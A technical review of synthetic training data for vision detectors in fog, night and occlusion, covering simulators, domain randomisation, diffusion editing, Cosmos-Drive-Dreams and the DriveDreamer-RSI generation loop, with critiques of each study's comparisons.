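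The score of 64.7 at 50 m visibility is suspiciously high. The test includes vehicles up to 100 m away, and at 75 m a car keeps only about 1% of its contrast, or at most 3 of 255 brightness steps. A detector may be able to use a difference that small if the simulated camera adds little noise, but sensor noise would probably hide it in a real image.

In the third experiment, adding radar to a detector that used camera and lidar raised mAP from 76.8 to 77.8 in light fog, from 76.1 to 77.3 in moderate fog and from 65.5 to 66.3 in dense fog. The gain did not grow steadily as the fog thickened, as it should if radar made up for what the camera and lidar lose in fog. The radar faces forward and covers only 43% of the labelled vehicles in range, which may limit the benefit. The version with radar also trained for 13 more rounds, starting from the trained camera and lidar model, and this extra training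 alone could explain a gain of about one point.

All three experiments trained and tested their models inside CARLA. None of them shows how the methods compare in real fog.

### The appearance gap and the content gap

Simulated images differ from real ones in appearance and content. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues, 2023) defines both gaps in terms of an image x, its bounding boxes B and their classes C. The appearance gap is a difference in P(x | B, C), meaning that the same objects in the same places look different. Materials, lighting and sensor noise contribute to it. The content gap is a difference in P(C) or P(B | C), meaning that different objects occur, or the same objects occur in different sizes, places or numbers.

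*From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) gives two examples of problems with training in simulation. A model trained on simulated daylight may fail at dusk because of the appearance gap, and it may miss a child running across the street because no child did so in the training data.

FogDrive has a large content gap. It contains no labelled pedestrians and no bicycles or motorcycles. Parked vehicles were also removed, because CARLA treats them as scenery and gives them no labels. The dataset therefore has no scenes of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and more realistic rendering would not add them.

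Together, the two gaps can reduce accuracy substantially. Prabhu and colleagues report that a car detector trained on 10,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* scored 41.8 on real street images from Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes scored 62.1.

Developers can close part of the content gap by weighting the training examples. If distant cars make up 10% of the simulated cars but 30% of the real ones, each simulated distant car can count three times. Prabhu and colleagues compute such weights from the sizes and positions of the bounding boxes. Weighting can't add objects that never occur in the simulation, so if pedestrians are missing, developers have to add them to the scenes.

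### Random variation or realism

One approach to the appearance gap between simulated and real images aims to make the simulation look real. The other, domain randomisation, varies textures, lights and layout so widely that real images look to the model like one more variation.

Tobin and colleagues introduced the second approach in 2017. They argued that no simulator can reproduce every property of a real camera, so they randomised as much of the rendering as they could and trained a model to locate objects. Tremblay and colleagues applied the idea to cars the following year. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tremblay's randomised images trained a better detector for the real KITTI dataset than Virtual KITTI did, even though Virtual KITTI was modelled on the real dataset. Hodan and colleagues then found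 evidence that realism helps. Detectors performed better when the rendering of their training images was more physically accurate, and when the objects were placed in plausible surroundings.

These experiments changed many variables at once. Vanherle and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by pairing photographs of metal parts with rendered copies that matched their poses and lighting. Other rendered versions varied the poses, the lighting or both. When detectors were trained from scratch on equal numbers of images, random lighting gave the best results among the synthetic sets. Random poses with the copied lighting gave an average precision of only 5.

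When the detectors started from weights trained on real photographs, the exact copy became the best synthetic dataset, even though it was much smaller than the others. The researchers argue that random lighting stops a model from relying on unrealistic colours and textures, but a pretrained model already has features suited to real ones. Most developers start from pretrained weights, so this result weakens the case for randomising everything, although the test set held only about 100 real images.

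Araya-Martinez and colleagues ran a larger test on 508 real images of 32 kinds of industrial part. They trained a detector six times on each set of 4,000 synthetic images and averaged the scores:

| Shape of the parts | Surface of the parts | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Design files | Realistic materials, made by hand | 92.5 |
| 3D scan of the real part | Random materials | 92.8 |
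| 3D scan of the real part | Scanned surface | 86.6 |

Random surfaces gave better results in both pairs. Replacing random backgrounds with a scan of the real test environment made no clear difference (92.1 against 92.5 with the handmade materials).

Random materials helped in a simulation that was otherwise fairly realistic, so the result doesn't show that randomness helps in general. The materials were physically plausible, and the camera matched the real one. When the researchers switched off one feature at a time, accuracy fell most without the simulated gravity that made the parts lie naturally. The best approach in this study was therefore to vary the surfaces and keep the arrangement physically believable. Shape and size distinguish many of these parts, so a detector loses little when their surfaces change. The advantage of random materials disappeared once the researchers added ten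 real images to the training set (98.8 against 98.7).

In *DemoFoundry* (2026), however, training on realistic images worked better than training on randomised ones. A robot had to put a can on a tray under lighting that differed from the original demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts after training on photorealistic variations from a video generator, and in 2 of 30 after training on randomised simulator images. The experiment tested a robot's control system rather than a detector, but it suggests that randomisation is not necessarily the safe choice.

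*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) reports that brain imaging models trained on deliberately unrealistic scans were not always the most accurate, but they worked well on unusual scans and avoided gross errors.

### Translating rendered images towards real ones

Another way to reduce the appearance gap is to keep the simulated scene but change how it looks. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. For every pixel, the simulator exports the base colour, the distance, the direction the surface faces, and how metallic and rough the surface is. The diffusion model uses these properties and a text prompt to generate a more realistic video.

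Real videos don't come with such properties, so another network has to estimate them, and its estimates contain errors. Lu and colleagues therefore trained the generator in two stages. They first trained it on simulated videos, where the properties are exact. They then froze the part that processes the properties and trained additional parameters on real videos, so that the generator could learn realistic light and texture without learning the errors.

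In tests on real street photographs, detectors trained on the translated videos scored 40.6, compared with 35.1 for those trained on the original renderings, and mean IoU for segmentation rose from 32.4 to 40.8.

Translation does not narrow the content gap. If the simulator put no pedestrian behind a van, the translated video should have none either, and traffic that is too orderly in the simulator stays too orderly. Translation can also make labels inaccurate, because generators may shift an object's edges or change its size while its bounding box stays the same.

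The remaining difference may involve more than surface appearance. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, cites evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into whole objects. This evidence fits poorly with Vanherle and colleagues' explanation, which attributes most of the problem to colours and textures.

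### Rebuilding recorded streets

Developers can also build a 3D scene from a recorded drive. Neural radiance fields (NeRFs) do this with a network that learns the colour and density at each point in space. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. In both cases, software adjusts the model until its renderings match the recorded images. Developers can then move the camera, remove a car or add another.

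Both gaps should be smaller than in a handmade town because the surfaces and street layout come from recordings. Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scenes help on real data in *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*. They rebuilt the training scenes of nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras per car, and inserted vehicles, traffic cones and barriers. The software chose random positions on the road and rejected those where the new object would collide with something or where too little of it would be visible. It measured visibility as the share of the object's blobs that were closer to the camera than the rest of the scene.

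The researchers then trained two detectors and tested them on real nuScenes images:

| Training data | Six-camera detector, mAP | Single-camera detector, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 33.9 | 31.2 |
| Real images, trained twice as long | 35.8 | 32.6 |
| Real and edited images, trained twice as long | 37.2 | 33.2 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which shows gains of 1.4 and 0.6 points. Comparing the first and last rows would attribute to the edited images improvements that came mostly from longer training. Variety of appearance mattered little, since the six-camera detector still scored 36.9 with one 3D model per class instead of about ten.

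Increasing occlusion barely changed the score for all objects, which was 36.4 when new objects overlapped existing ones as much as possible and 36.5 when they overlapped little. The researchers did not score hidden objects separately, and they inserted no pedestrians, so the invented detector could still benefit from scenes with more occlusion.

*DreamDrive* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the 3D scene from a generated video, so it doesn't need a recorded drive. Adding its images to real nuScenes data raised the score for locating vehicles on a map from 36.0 to 37.2. Training on the synthetic images alone gave 32.6.

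Reconstruction is weakest in some of the conditions that matter most for robustness. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reports that no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. Scans also store light and shadows as if they were part of the surface, which Araya-Martinez and colleagues blame for the low score of their scanned surfaces. A street recorded at noon would keep its noon shadows when rendered at midnight. Recording at night avoids those shadows, but the car's headlamps move with it and change the brightness of every surface they pass.

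## Generating and editing images with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns from photographs what night and rain look like, so nobody has to model them by hand. It can generate new scenes in these conditions or add the conditions to existing images. Unlike a simulator, it does not record which objects it draws, so an object can be in the labels but missing from the image.

### How diffusion makes an image

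A diffusion model learns by predicting noise. Training repeats three steps:

1. Software takes a photograph and adds random noise, at a strength that varies from barely visible to total.
2. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise strength and usually a caption, and predicts the noise.
3. Software compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

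A pixel with value x and noise ε becomes

√a × x + √(1 − a) × ε,

where a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). For example, with x = 0.8, ε = −0.5 and a = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network predicts the noise correctly, solving the formula for x gives back 0.8. If it predicts −0.3, the result is 0.65.

To make an image, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this, often 20 to 50 times. The early steps set the broad layout, and the later ones add edges and texture. Different starting noise gives a different image. The caption also affects the result, because the network has learned which images go with which words.

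Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image to save computing time. The widely used Stable Diffusion turns each 8-by-8-pixel block into one position. A distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 tall then occupies 2 by 5 positions, which leaves little room for detail in the face or legs.

### Constraints that keep old labels valid

A caption such as "a man behind a van at night" doesn't determine which pixels the man occupies, so developers often also give the model a picture of the layout. ControlNet, a common tool for this, adds a second network that takes a depth map, outlines or a drawing of the object boxes and passes its features to the diffusion model at every step. Developers train this second network on pairs of layouts and photographs while keeping the original model fixed. The boxes in the layout then serve as labels for the new image.

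An existing photograph can also constrain the output. The software adds some noise to the photograph, but not enough to erase its broad layout, and then removes the noise. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) uses this method to make detector training images without training the generator further. The result stays close to the original when little noise is added. More noise lets the model change the weather, but the model may also move or lose objects, starting with small ones, because even moderate noise hides fine detail. Newer editing models take the photograph and a text instruction as separate inputs. In inpainting, the model redraws only the pixels inside a mask.

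None of these constraints guarantees a match. A pedestrian who fills 0.01% of the image has little effect on the training error. During generation, *ReCon* (2025) corrects regions that drift from their boxes, but this raised a detector's mAP only slightly, from 34.9 with plain ControlNet to 35.3.

### Whole scenes, edits and insertions

More freedom for the generator means more variety, and usually more risk to the labels.

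| Method | What can vary | Source of the boxes | Main risk to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation from text | Everything | A detector or a person, afterwards | Hard objects stay unlabelled |
| Generation from a layout | Appearance, weather, light | The layout | An object never appears in its box |
| Editing a whole image | Weather, light, surfaces | The original image | The edit erases or reshapes an object |
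| Inserting one object | That object and its edges | The original boxes plus one | The object doesn't fill its box |

Generation from text suits the invented detector least, because people would have to draw the boxes for its hidden pedestrians.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four generative editors with two libraries of rule-based filters for whole-image editing. Each tool added fog, rain, snow or darkness to the same 40 clear street photographs. Three vision-language models accepted a result if the condition looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 95% of the results from Qwen, the best editor, and 26% of those from the better filter library.

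The judges rejected images from the two kinds of tool for different reasons. For that library, 97.5% of the rejections cited only an unrealistic look, while for Qwen, two thirds cited only altered content. The Qwen figure is based on about 25 rejections. Judges looking at a whole street may also easily overlook one missing pedestrian, so the true rate of altered content could be higher. The judges had different standards, with one accepting 44% of all the altered images and another 76%.

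Inserting a single object is less likely to make the labels of other objects wrong. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) redrew 372 objects in real driving scenes. An ordinary object detector performed well on the new objects, and its boxes for the other objects were unaffected.

But a detector may learn little from objects it finds easily, and *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found that objects inpainted into street scenes seemed relatively easy to detect. It is also unclear whether generating an object works better than pasting one in. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026), diffusion produced the best sign detector when training used all or a tenth of the real data, but pasting produced the best one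 with half or a fifth. The test had only 84 signs, so this pattern is probably noise.

*Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* keeps the original objects and generates the rest of the image. Software arranges cut-out objects on a blank canvas, and a diffusion model draws a scene that follows their outlines. The model's own versions of the objects are often nonsensical, so the software pastes the originals back over them. This keeps the bounding boxes exact while allowing the surroundings to vary freely.

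### Cosmos-Drive-Dreams

The most extensive driving test of generation from a layout comes from NVIDIA. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, used a world model, here a generative video model that produces driving scenes from maps, object boxes and text. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Software draws the lane lines, road edges, signs and 3D object boxes of a recorded clip as a plain video from the car's camera position.
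2. A language model rewrites the clip's caption for other conditions. Its instructions are to change the weather or time of day and leave the scene and actions alone.
3. The world model generates a four-second front-camera video from the drawn layout and the new caption.
4. For cars with six cameras, another model extends about the first two seconds to the other five views.
5. A vision-language model looks for vanished objects, distorted shapes and other visual faults, and the pipeline discards clips that fail.

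Each real clip yields seven variants: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. The filter discarded only 3% of the output, but it checks whether the video looks consistent, not whether each labelled box still contains its object. It can therefore accept a video in which a labelled pedestrian never appears, since the absence causes no visible glitch.

Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with or without additions, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. They also tried Albumentations, a library of ordinary image filters, in place of the generated video. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1:

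| Training data | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Half as many filtered clips added | 0.548 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Equally many filtered clips added | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Half as many generated clips added | 0.564 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| Equally many generated clips added | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

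Generated clips gave the best results in every column, but ordinary filters achieved about half of that improvement in rain and fog. Comparing generated clips with filters is fairer than comparing them with real clips alone. Adding clips makes each pass through the training data longer, and the researchers kept the number of passes the same, so the detector trained only on real clips appears to have had fewer training steps.

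The benefit shrank as real data increased. With 2,000 real clips, generated video raised the fog score by 9.4% relative to real data alone. With 20,000, the gain was 2.4%.

Results for vehicle detection were less consistent. The score is a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance, on a scale of 0 to 100. With one camera and 2,000 real clips, adding 1,000 generated clips raised the score from 29.9 to 33.2, and adding 2,000 raised it to 33.7. With six cameras, adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised it from 33.3 to 34.5, but adding an equal number raised it only to 33.5. In fog, the equal mix scored 31.7, slightly below the 32.0 for real data alone. Errors in the five extended views could explain this, though differences of a point may also be due to chance.

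Ren and colleagues found that adding generated video to 1,000 hand-labelled real clips improved vehicle detection as much as having about nine times as many real clips. However, the layouts for the generated video came from 52,000 other real clips with automatic labels. The researchers did not report results for a detector trained directly on those clips, which would show how much the generator itself added.

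#### What the generator had already seen

The two thousand 20-second clips total about 11 hours of driving. The world model had already trained on tens of millions of general video clips, and then on about 20,000 hours of driving that NVIDIA selected to cover a target mix of weather, lighting and traffic. The rain and fog in the generated videos come from this earlier training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a team can make up for missing rain data with 11 hours of driving and some computing power.

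A company with such an archive can instead search it for real rain and label that. A small team without one can still benefit from recordings it could never have collected, because NVIDIA has published the weights of the video generator trained on them. The team should still ask whether those recordings include the condition missing from its own data. A generator trained on few examples of people half hidden behind vans at night will probably draw them badly.

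The published dataset also needs checking. Its 81,802 generated clips are exactly seven variants of two segments from each of 5,843 real clips, so the researchers must have either skipped the filter or replaced every clip that failed it.

### Blending generated and rendered images

The ACDC study, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tried to limit invented detail by mixing each diffusion image with the image it came from. The originals here are CARLA renderings, not photographs. In the main version, a diffusion model redraws the scene from the simulator's map of object classes, and software mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

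blended pixel = w × generated pixel + (1 − w) × rendered pixel.

The weight w depends on what the pixel shows. It is 0.9 for buildings, plants and sky, 0.8 for road, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. The generator can therefore repaint the background freely, while objects that matter for safety stay close to the rendering. For example, if a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 in the rendering and the generator replaces it with a wall of brightness 160, the blended pixel has a brightness of 90. The person remains faintly visible, so the label stays roughly correct. However, pedestrians and cars also keep most of their simulated look.

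A second version is built on ControlNet, which tends to erase small objects. This version also protects those objects and regions whose content differs too much from the rendering. It kept the images accurate but allowed less variety.

The researchers combined some of these blended images with filtered photographs and with photographs that a separate network had translated into bad weather. They added this mix to clear-weather training data for a segmentation model and tested the model on real ACDC scenes:

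| Added training data | Night | Rain | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Filtered photographs only | 60.6 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Full mix | 60.5 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 62.1 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The paper reports a night gain of 4.62% relative to the starting score, which is 2.7 points in absolute terms. Filtered photographs alone did just as well at night, so the experiment provides no evidence that diffusion helped there. The full mix beat filtered photographs alone mainly in clear weather.

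In a separate test on object detection, the best synthetic set used no diffusion and scored 33.0, compared with 32.5 for filters and 32.3 and 32.2 for two versions that used diffusion. The benefit of blending is hard to judge. Adding images from the main diffusion model to the renderings lowered the detection score from 29.9 to 20.6, but the paper calls those images unblended in its text and blended in its table.

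### Half-hidden pedestrians at night

A civilian study, *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), addresses a problem close to the invented detector's. It turned 4,266 labelled daytime street photographs into night scenes and kept the pedestrian boxes. The edit adds no new obstacles, but pedestrians who were half hidden in the original photographs stay half hidden.

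George and colleagues trained the generator with several penalties. One compares matching patches of the day and night images and penalises changes in content. Another applies if a fixed pedestrian detector, run on the night image, no longer finds people in the original boxes. A third penalises night images that don't resemble real night photographs from the same dataset.

They then fine-tuned a daytime pedestrian detector on different sets of images and tested it on real night scenes. The score is the miss rate averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image, so lower is better.

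| Images used for fine-tuning | All pedestrians | Occluded pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 31% |
| Edits from a text instruction | 37% | 46% |
| Edits from an existing day-to-night model | 21% | 31% |
| George and colleagues' edits | 16% | 25% |
| The same edits and about 850 real night images | 14% | 23% |
| 4,000 real night images | 14% | 22% |

The new edits gave two thirds of the improvement that real night images gave for occluded pedestrians. The benefit was smaller with a second detector, whose miss rate for occluded pedestrians fell from 36% to 33% after training on the edits and to 28% after training on real night images.

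Text-guided editing did serious harm, but the comparison was uneven. Neither of the other editors was trained on this dataset, and the text-guided one first shrank each photograph from 1,920 by 1,024 pixels to 576 by 320. This reduces a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 64 tall to 6 by 20.

The method also needs real night images to train the generator, though not their labels. It penalizes images in which an existing detector can't find the pedestrians, which may make pedestrians easier to see than on a real night street. Removing that penalty raised the miss rate for occluded pedestrians by 1 to 2 points, so on balance the penalty helped.

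### Foliage and netting over vehicles

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* tested whether generated cover works better than black bars. The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncovered military vehicles of 15 types. The detector scored an mAP of 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface's appearance but leaves the outline mostly intact.

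They then used two image editors, Qwen and Flux, to add each kind of cover to the training photographs. The table shows mAP on the real covered vehicles, averaged over three runs, when a quarter of the training images were synthetic.

| Added training images | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
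| Qwen edits | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edits from a fine-tuned Qwen | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Qwen's edits raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Black bars gave more than half of that gain for netting but less than a quarter for foliage, so realistic cover mattered much more for foliage. Flux's edits scored barely higher than black bars for either type of cover, so the choice of generator can matter as much as whether to use one.

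For multi-spectral cover, training on images from either editor made the detector worse, probably because such cover is rare in ordinary photo collections and the editors had not learned its appearance. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14 pairs of images with and without the cover fixed this. The detector then reached its best score, 79.8, when half the training images were synthetic, compared with 75.4 when it was trained on real images alone. Fine-tuning didn't help with foliage and netting, which Qwen could already draw well.

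Too many synthetic images reduced the benefit. Over all three kinds of cover, the scores were:

| Synthetic share of training images | Qwen | Flux | Black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 61.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 63.8 | 48.6 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 30.0 | 54.7 |

Flux's detector also fell to 28.4 on uncovered vehicles when trained only on synthetic images. The researchers conclude that it had learned visual flaws that real photographs don't have. They always used 1,080 synthetic images and changed the synthetic share by repeating the 360 real ones, using each nine times for the 25% mix and three times for the 50% mix. The experiment therefore shows that detectors still need real images during training, not that 1,080 synthetic images are too many.

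People flagged about 10% of the images for problems such as missing or enlarged parts, but removing these images made no meaningful difference. People had also checked the boxes on the edited images, which may explain why the remaining faults did little harm.

These vehicles were mostly large and plainly visible in the photographs, and the hard part was telling similar types apart. Finding a small figure behind a van is a different task, so the gains may not carry over.

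### A field in which AugMix was hard to beat

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on images that are rare in public photo collections. Its dataset had 362 photographs of 211 actors and medical mannequins with simulated injuries, taken for a robot that helps find casualties after disasters. Four hours of setup and photography usually produced only 8 to 16 usable pictures, so synthetic data should be most valuable in a field like this.

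For each of five classification tasks, the researchers expanded every class to 2,000 training images, using one method at a time, and tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs of other people. The baseline was AugMix, which blends several copies of an image, each with simple alterations. The researchers compared it with seven generative methods, including a GPT image model, diffusion models fine-tuned on the training photographs, and editors that create variations of existing photographs. None of the seven beat AugMix in all five tasks.

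That verdict is a little too harsh on the best editing methods. In a second experiment with a different classifier, one method that combined fine-tuning with editing beat AugMix in four of the five tasks, by 1.2 to 9.3 points, and lost the fifth by 0.9. But the test photographs showed only about 60 people, and no method did well in both experiments. With the GPT images, the first classifier got better at recognizing severe bleeding, but the second did 15 points worse than with AugMix.

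The same pattern appeared on a larger set of weld photographs. Recall, averaged over good and defective welds, was 80.5% with AugMix and between 75.4% and 77.8% with the generative methods.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers trained with AugMix on about 50 of the best generated images from each of five methods. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these than on comparable real photographs. The generated images showed clean, well-lit, typical injuries, while the real photographs had dirt, bad angles and poor light. Because the classifiers already handled the generated images well, training on them would do little to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

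This fits the results for multi-spectral cover. Foliage is common in photographs, so an editing model can add it convincingly without further training. Simulated injuries and weld defects are uncommon, and even fine-tuning on the available pictures did not reliably beat AugMix. Generators work best for conditions that are rare in the developer's own data but common in the generator's training data.

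### How generators fail

#### Vanished objects

Software can check an edited image by running the same detector before and after the edit. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the original but not in the edited version, a reviewer can inspect the image. This check won't work for pedestrians the detector missed in the original, who matter most to the hypothetical detector's developers. For them, software can compare the contents of each labelled box before and after the edit and flag large changes for inspection. These changes aren't necessarily errors, because darkness also changes how a person looks.

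Generated fog causes a similar problem. Unlike an optical model, a caption such as "thick fog" does not specify visibility in metres, so developers would have to estimate it from the finished image before marking hidden objects as "ignore".

#### Night lighting

Real night images follow physical rules of lighting that a generator may only approximate. Headlamp light falls off roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian at 40 metres receives about a quarter as much as one at 20 metres. A model that edits a daytime photograph has to infer distances and the positions of the street lamps, and the picture can still look like night even if the model gets both wrong.

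If the generator leaves a distant pedestrian too bright in a night image, the detector learns from an easier case than it will meet on the road. If the generator makes the scene too dark, the bounding box may contain nothing visible. In Ruck and colleagues' test, the judges accepted 96% of the night images from Qwen and Gemini but only 18% of those from Flux, apparently because Flux made scenes so dark that their contents were hard to see. The images the judges accepted look like night, but the light in them may not fall where the car's headlamps would put it.

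#### Too little variety

A generator can produce thousands of images that are almost the same. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a diffusion model fine-tuned on a few examples produced coherent images that closely resembled one another, as did the GPT model. Models that produced more varied poses and viewpoints also produced more images with impossible anatomy.

Changing the weather in a clip adds images but no new traffic situations, because the seven Cosmos-Drive-Dreams variants of a clip all show the same street, traffic and camera path. A rainy version of a sunny recording has as many pedestrians as the original, in the same places, though real rain would probably have sent some of them indoors. If only ten people step out from behind vans in the original recordings, the generator can show the same ten encounters in seven kinds of weather and light.

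## Using the model's errors to choose what to generate

A generator that copies the mix of its source data mostly produces cases the model already handles. In the invented detector's test set, 40 of 5,300 pedestrians are out at night and more than half hidden. A thousand generated pedestrians in the same proportions would include about eight of them. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) calls this approach "open-loop" because the model's failures don't influence what the generator makes. The alternative is to measure the model's errors, generate images that target them, retrain and measure again.

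### The loop, step by step

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate | Developers score the model on labelled real scenes | If the same scenes give the final score, the result may look too good |
| 2. Rank | Software lists the scenes and classes with the lowest scores | Some scores are low by chance or because the image lacks signal |
| 3. Generate | A generator makes images for the top of the list | The generator may draw the same rare cases badly |
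| 4. Filter | Software discards faulty images | A strict filter removes hard images along with faulty ones |
| 5. Retrain | The model trains on real and generated images | Extra training steps can raise the score by themselves |
| 6. Evaluate again | The new scores set the next round's targets | Slices that scored badly by chance recover without any repair |

The earlier detector has a true recall of 70% on every slice, so the few slices that scored 50% by chance will score about 70% on fresh images even if nobody retrains the model. Developers who look only at the slices they chose to repair could easily mistake this 20-point gain for an effect of retraining. Testing the old model on the same fresh images would reveal the mistake.

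### DriveDreamer-RSI

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, ran this loop for three rounds on nuScenes, with a detector that locates objects in 3D from six cameras. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Each round works as follows:

1. The team scores the detector on 150 validation scenes and selects the 75 with the lowest average precision. For each one, software lists up to four classes on which the detector falls furthest below its usual score.
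2. Software retrieves 16 similar clips from the training set for each weak scene.
3. An agent built on a GPT-6 model receives images of the weak scene and the list of classes. It then edits the first frame of each retrieved clip by changing the weather or inserting objects.
4. A video generator extends the edited frame into labelled video for all six cameras.
5. The detector trains on the real data and all the synthetic video made so far.

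The retrieval step compares the layout of two scenes and the path the car takes through them:

similarity = 0.7 × cos(layouts) + 0.3 × cos(paths).

Each cosine is 1 when the two descriptions match in direction. A clip that scores 0.9 on layout and 0.5 on path gets 0.78 overall, just above the 0.76 for a clip with 0.7 on layout and 0.9 on path. The clips don't have to look alike, so a sunny clip can be used for a rainy scene and the agent can add the rain.

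#### Inserting an object and correcting its box

To insert an object, the agent chooses a class, a number and a side of the road. A vision-language model picks a spot in the front camera's view, and software uses the road's geometry and the typical size of such objects to place a 3D box there. An image editor then paints the object inside the area the box covers.

The painted object may be smaller than planned or stand slightly to one side. A second vision-language model draws a tight 2D box around what the editor painted, and software adjusts the 3D box until its outline in the image matches the 2D box. This "refit" bases the label on the picture instead of the plan. The outline alone cannot determine distance, because an object twice as large and twice as far away has the same outline, so the software also uses the road surface and typical object sizes.

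The agent sees the result of each edit before it chooses the next one. In the first round, 520 insertions failed, and in 431 of those cases the agent tried another insertion, usually on the other side of the road. Yao and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent wrote the whole plan in advance. Of its 1,248 insertions, 117 changed nothing in the target area, but the tools still accepted them and their boxes. A simple rule rejecting edits that leave the target area's pixels unchanged would have caught all 117, so this result supports checking each edit more than it supports using an agent.

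#### Results

The main comparison is with "replay", in which the video generator regenerates nearly the whole training set from the set's own first frames and labels. The table also gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
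| Real and replay | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| Real and one targeted round | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| Real and three targeted rounds | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

One round of targeted generation beat replay by 2.3 points with less than a fifth of the synthetic frames. Replay did little for motorcycles and construction vehicles and made the detector worse on bicycles. Targeted generation improved all three classes, which have the fewest labels in the training set.

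Between rounds, a language model summarises which edits worked and which were associated with better detection, and the agent receives this summary as advice in the next round. In the third round, 87% of insertion attempts succeeded with the advice and 66% without it. The detector gained 1.8 points between the first and third rounds with the advice and 0.9 without it.

Enlarging the detector's input from 448 × 256 to 1,024 × 576 pixels raised the score on real data alone from 31.3 to 39.8, a larger gain than the whole loop produced.

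### How far to trust the DriveDreamer-RSI scores

The loop used the same 150 validation scenes to choose what to generate and to compute the final scores. No validation image entered the training set, but in each round half of the validation scenes served as templates for new training data. If the detector did badly at a rainy junction with a construction vehicle, the loop could produce up to 16 clips with a similar layout and weather and more construction vehicles. The final scores then included the detector's results at that same junction.

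Testing on scenes that were not used to choose the data would show how much of the gain carries over to other streets. The team could have done this by taking targets from 75 of the validation scenes and scoring the detector on the other 75. Replay did not use the validation scenes, so targeted generation's lead over replay could well shrink on such a test.

Differences in training length also complicate the comparison. Every detector trained for 24 epochs, or passes through its data, so those with larger datasets took more training steps, as in the Cosmos-Drive-Dreams tests. The detector with three rounds of synthetic data processed 1.48 times as many frames as the real-only detector, and the replay detector processed 1.94 times as many. In Zanjani and colleagues' experiment with a different six-camera detector on nuScenes, doubling the training time on real images alone added 1.9 points.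 Replay gained 2.1 points here, and extra training could account for most of that.

If each round trains a new detector from scratch, replay had more training steps than targeted generation, so extra training does not explain why targeted generation did better. But one of the paper's formulas suggests that each round continues training the previous detector. In that case, the final detector trained for much longer than any other, which could explain the result.

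Replay also adds no new objects, while the agent inserts them. A fair test of targeting would insert the same number of objects into randomly chosen scenes. In the third round, Yao and colleagues tried random targets without the list of weak classes, but they compared only the edits, not the resulting detectors. The agent inserted objects in 34% of cases with random targets and in 97% with weak ones, so even a comparison of mAP would not have separated the effect of scene choice from that of the number of new objects.

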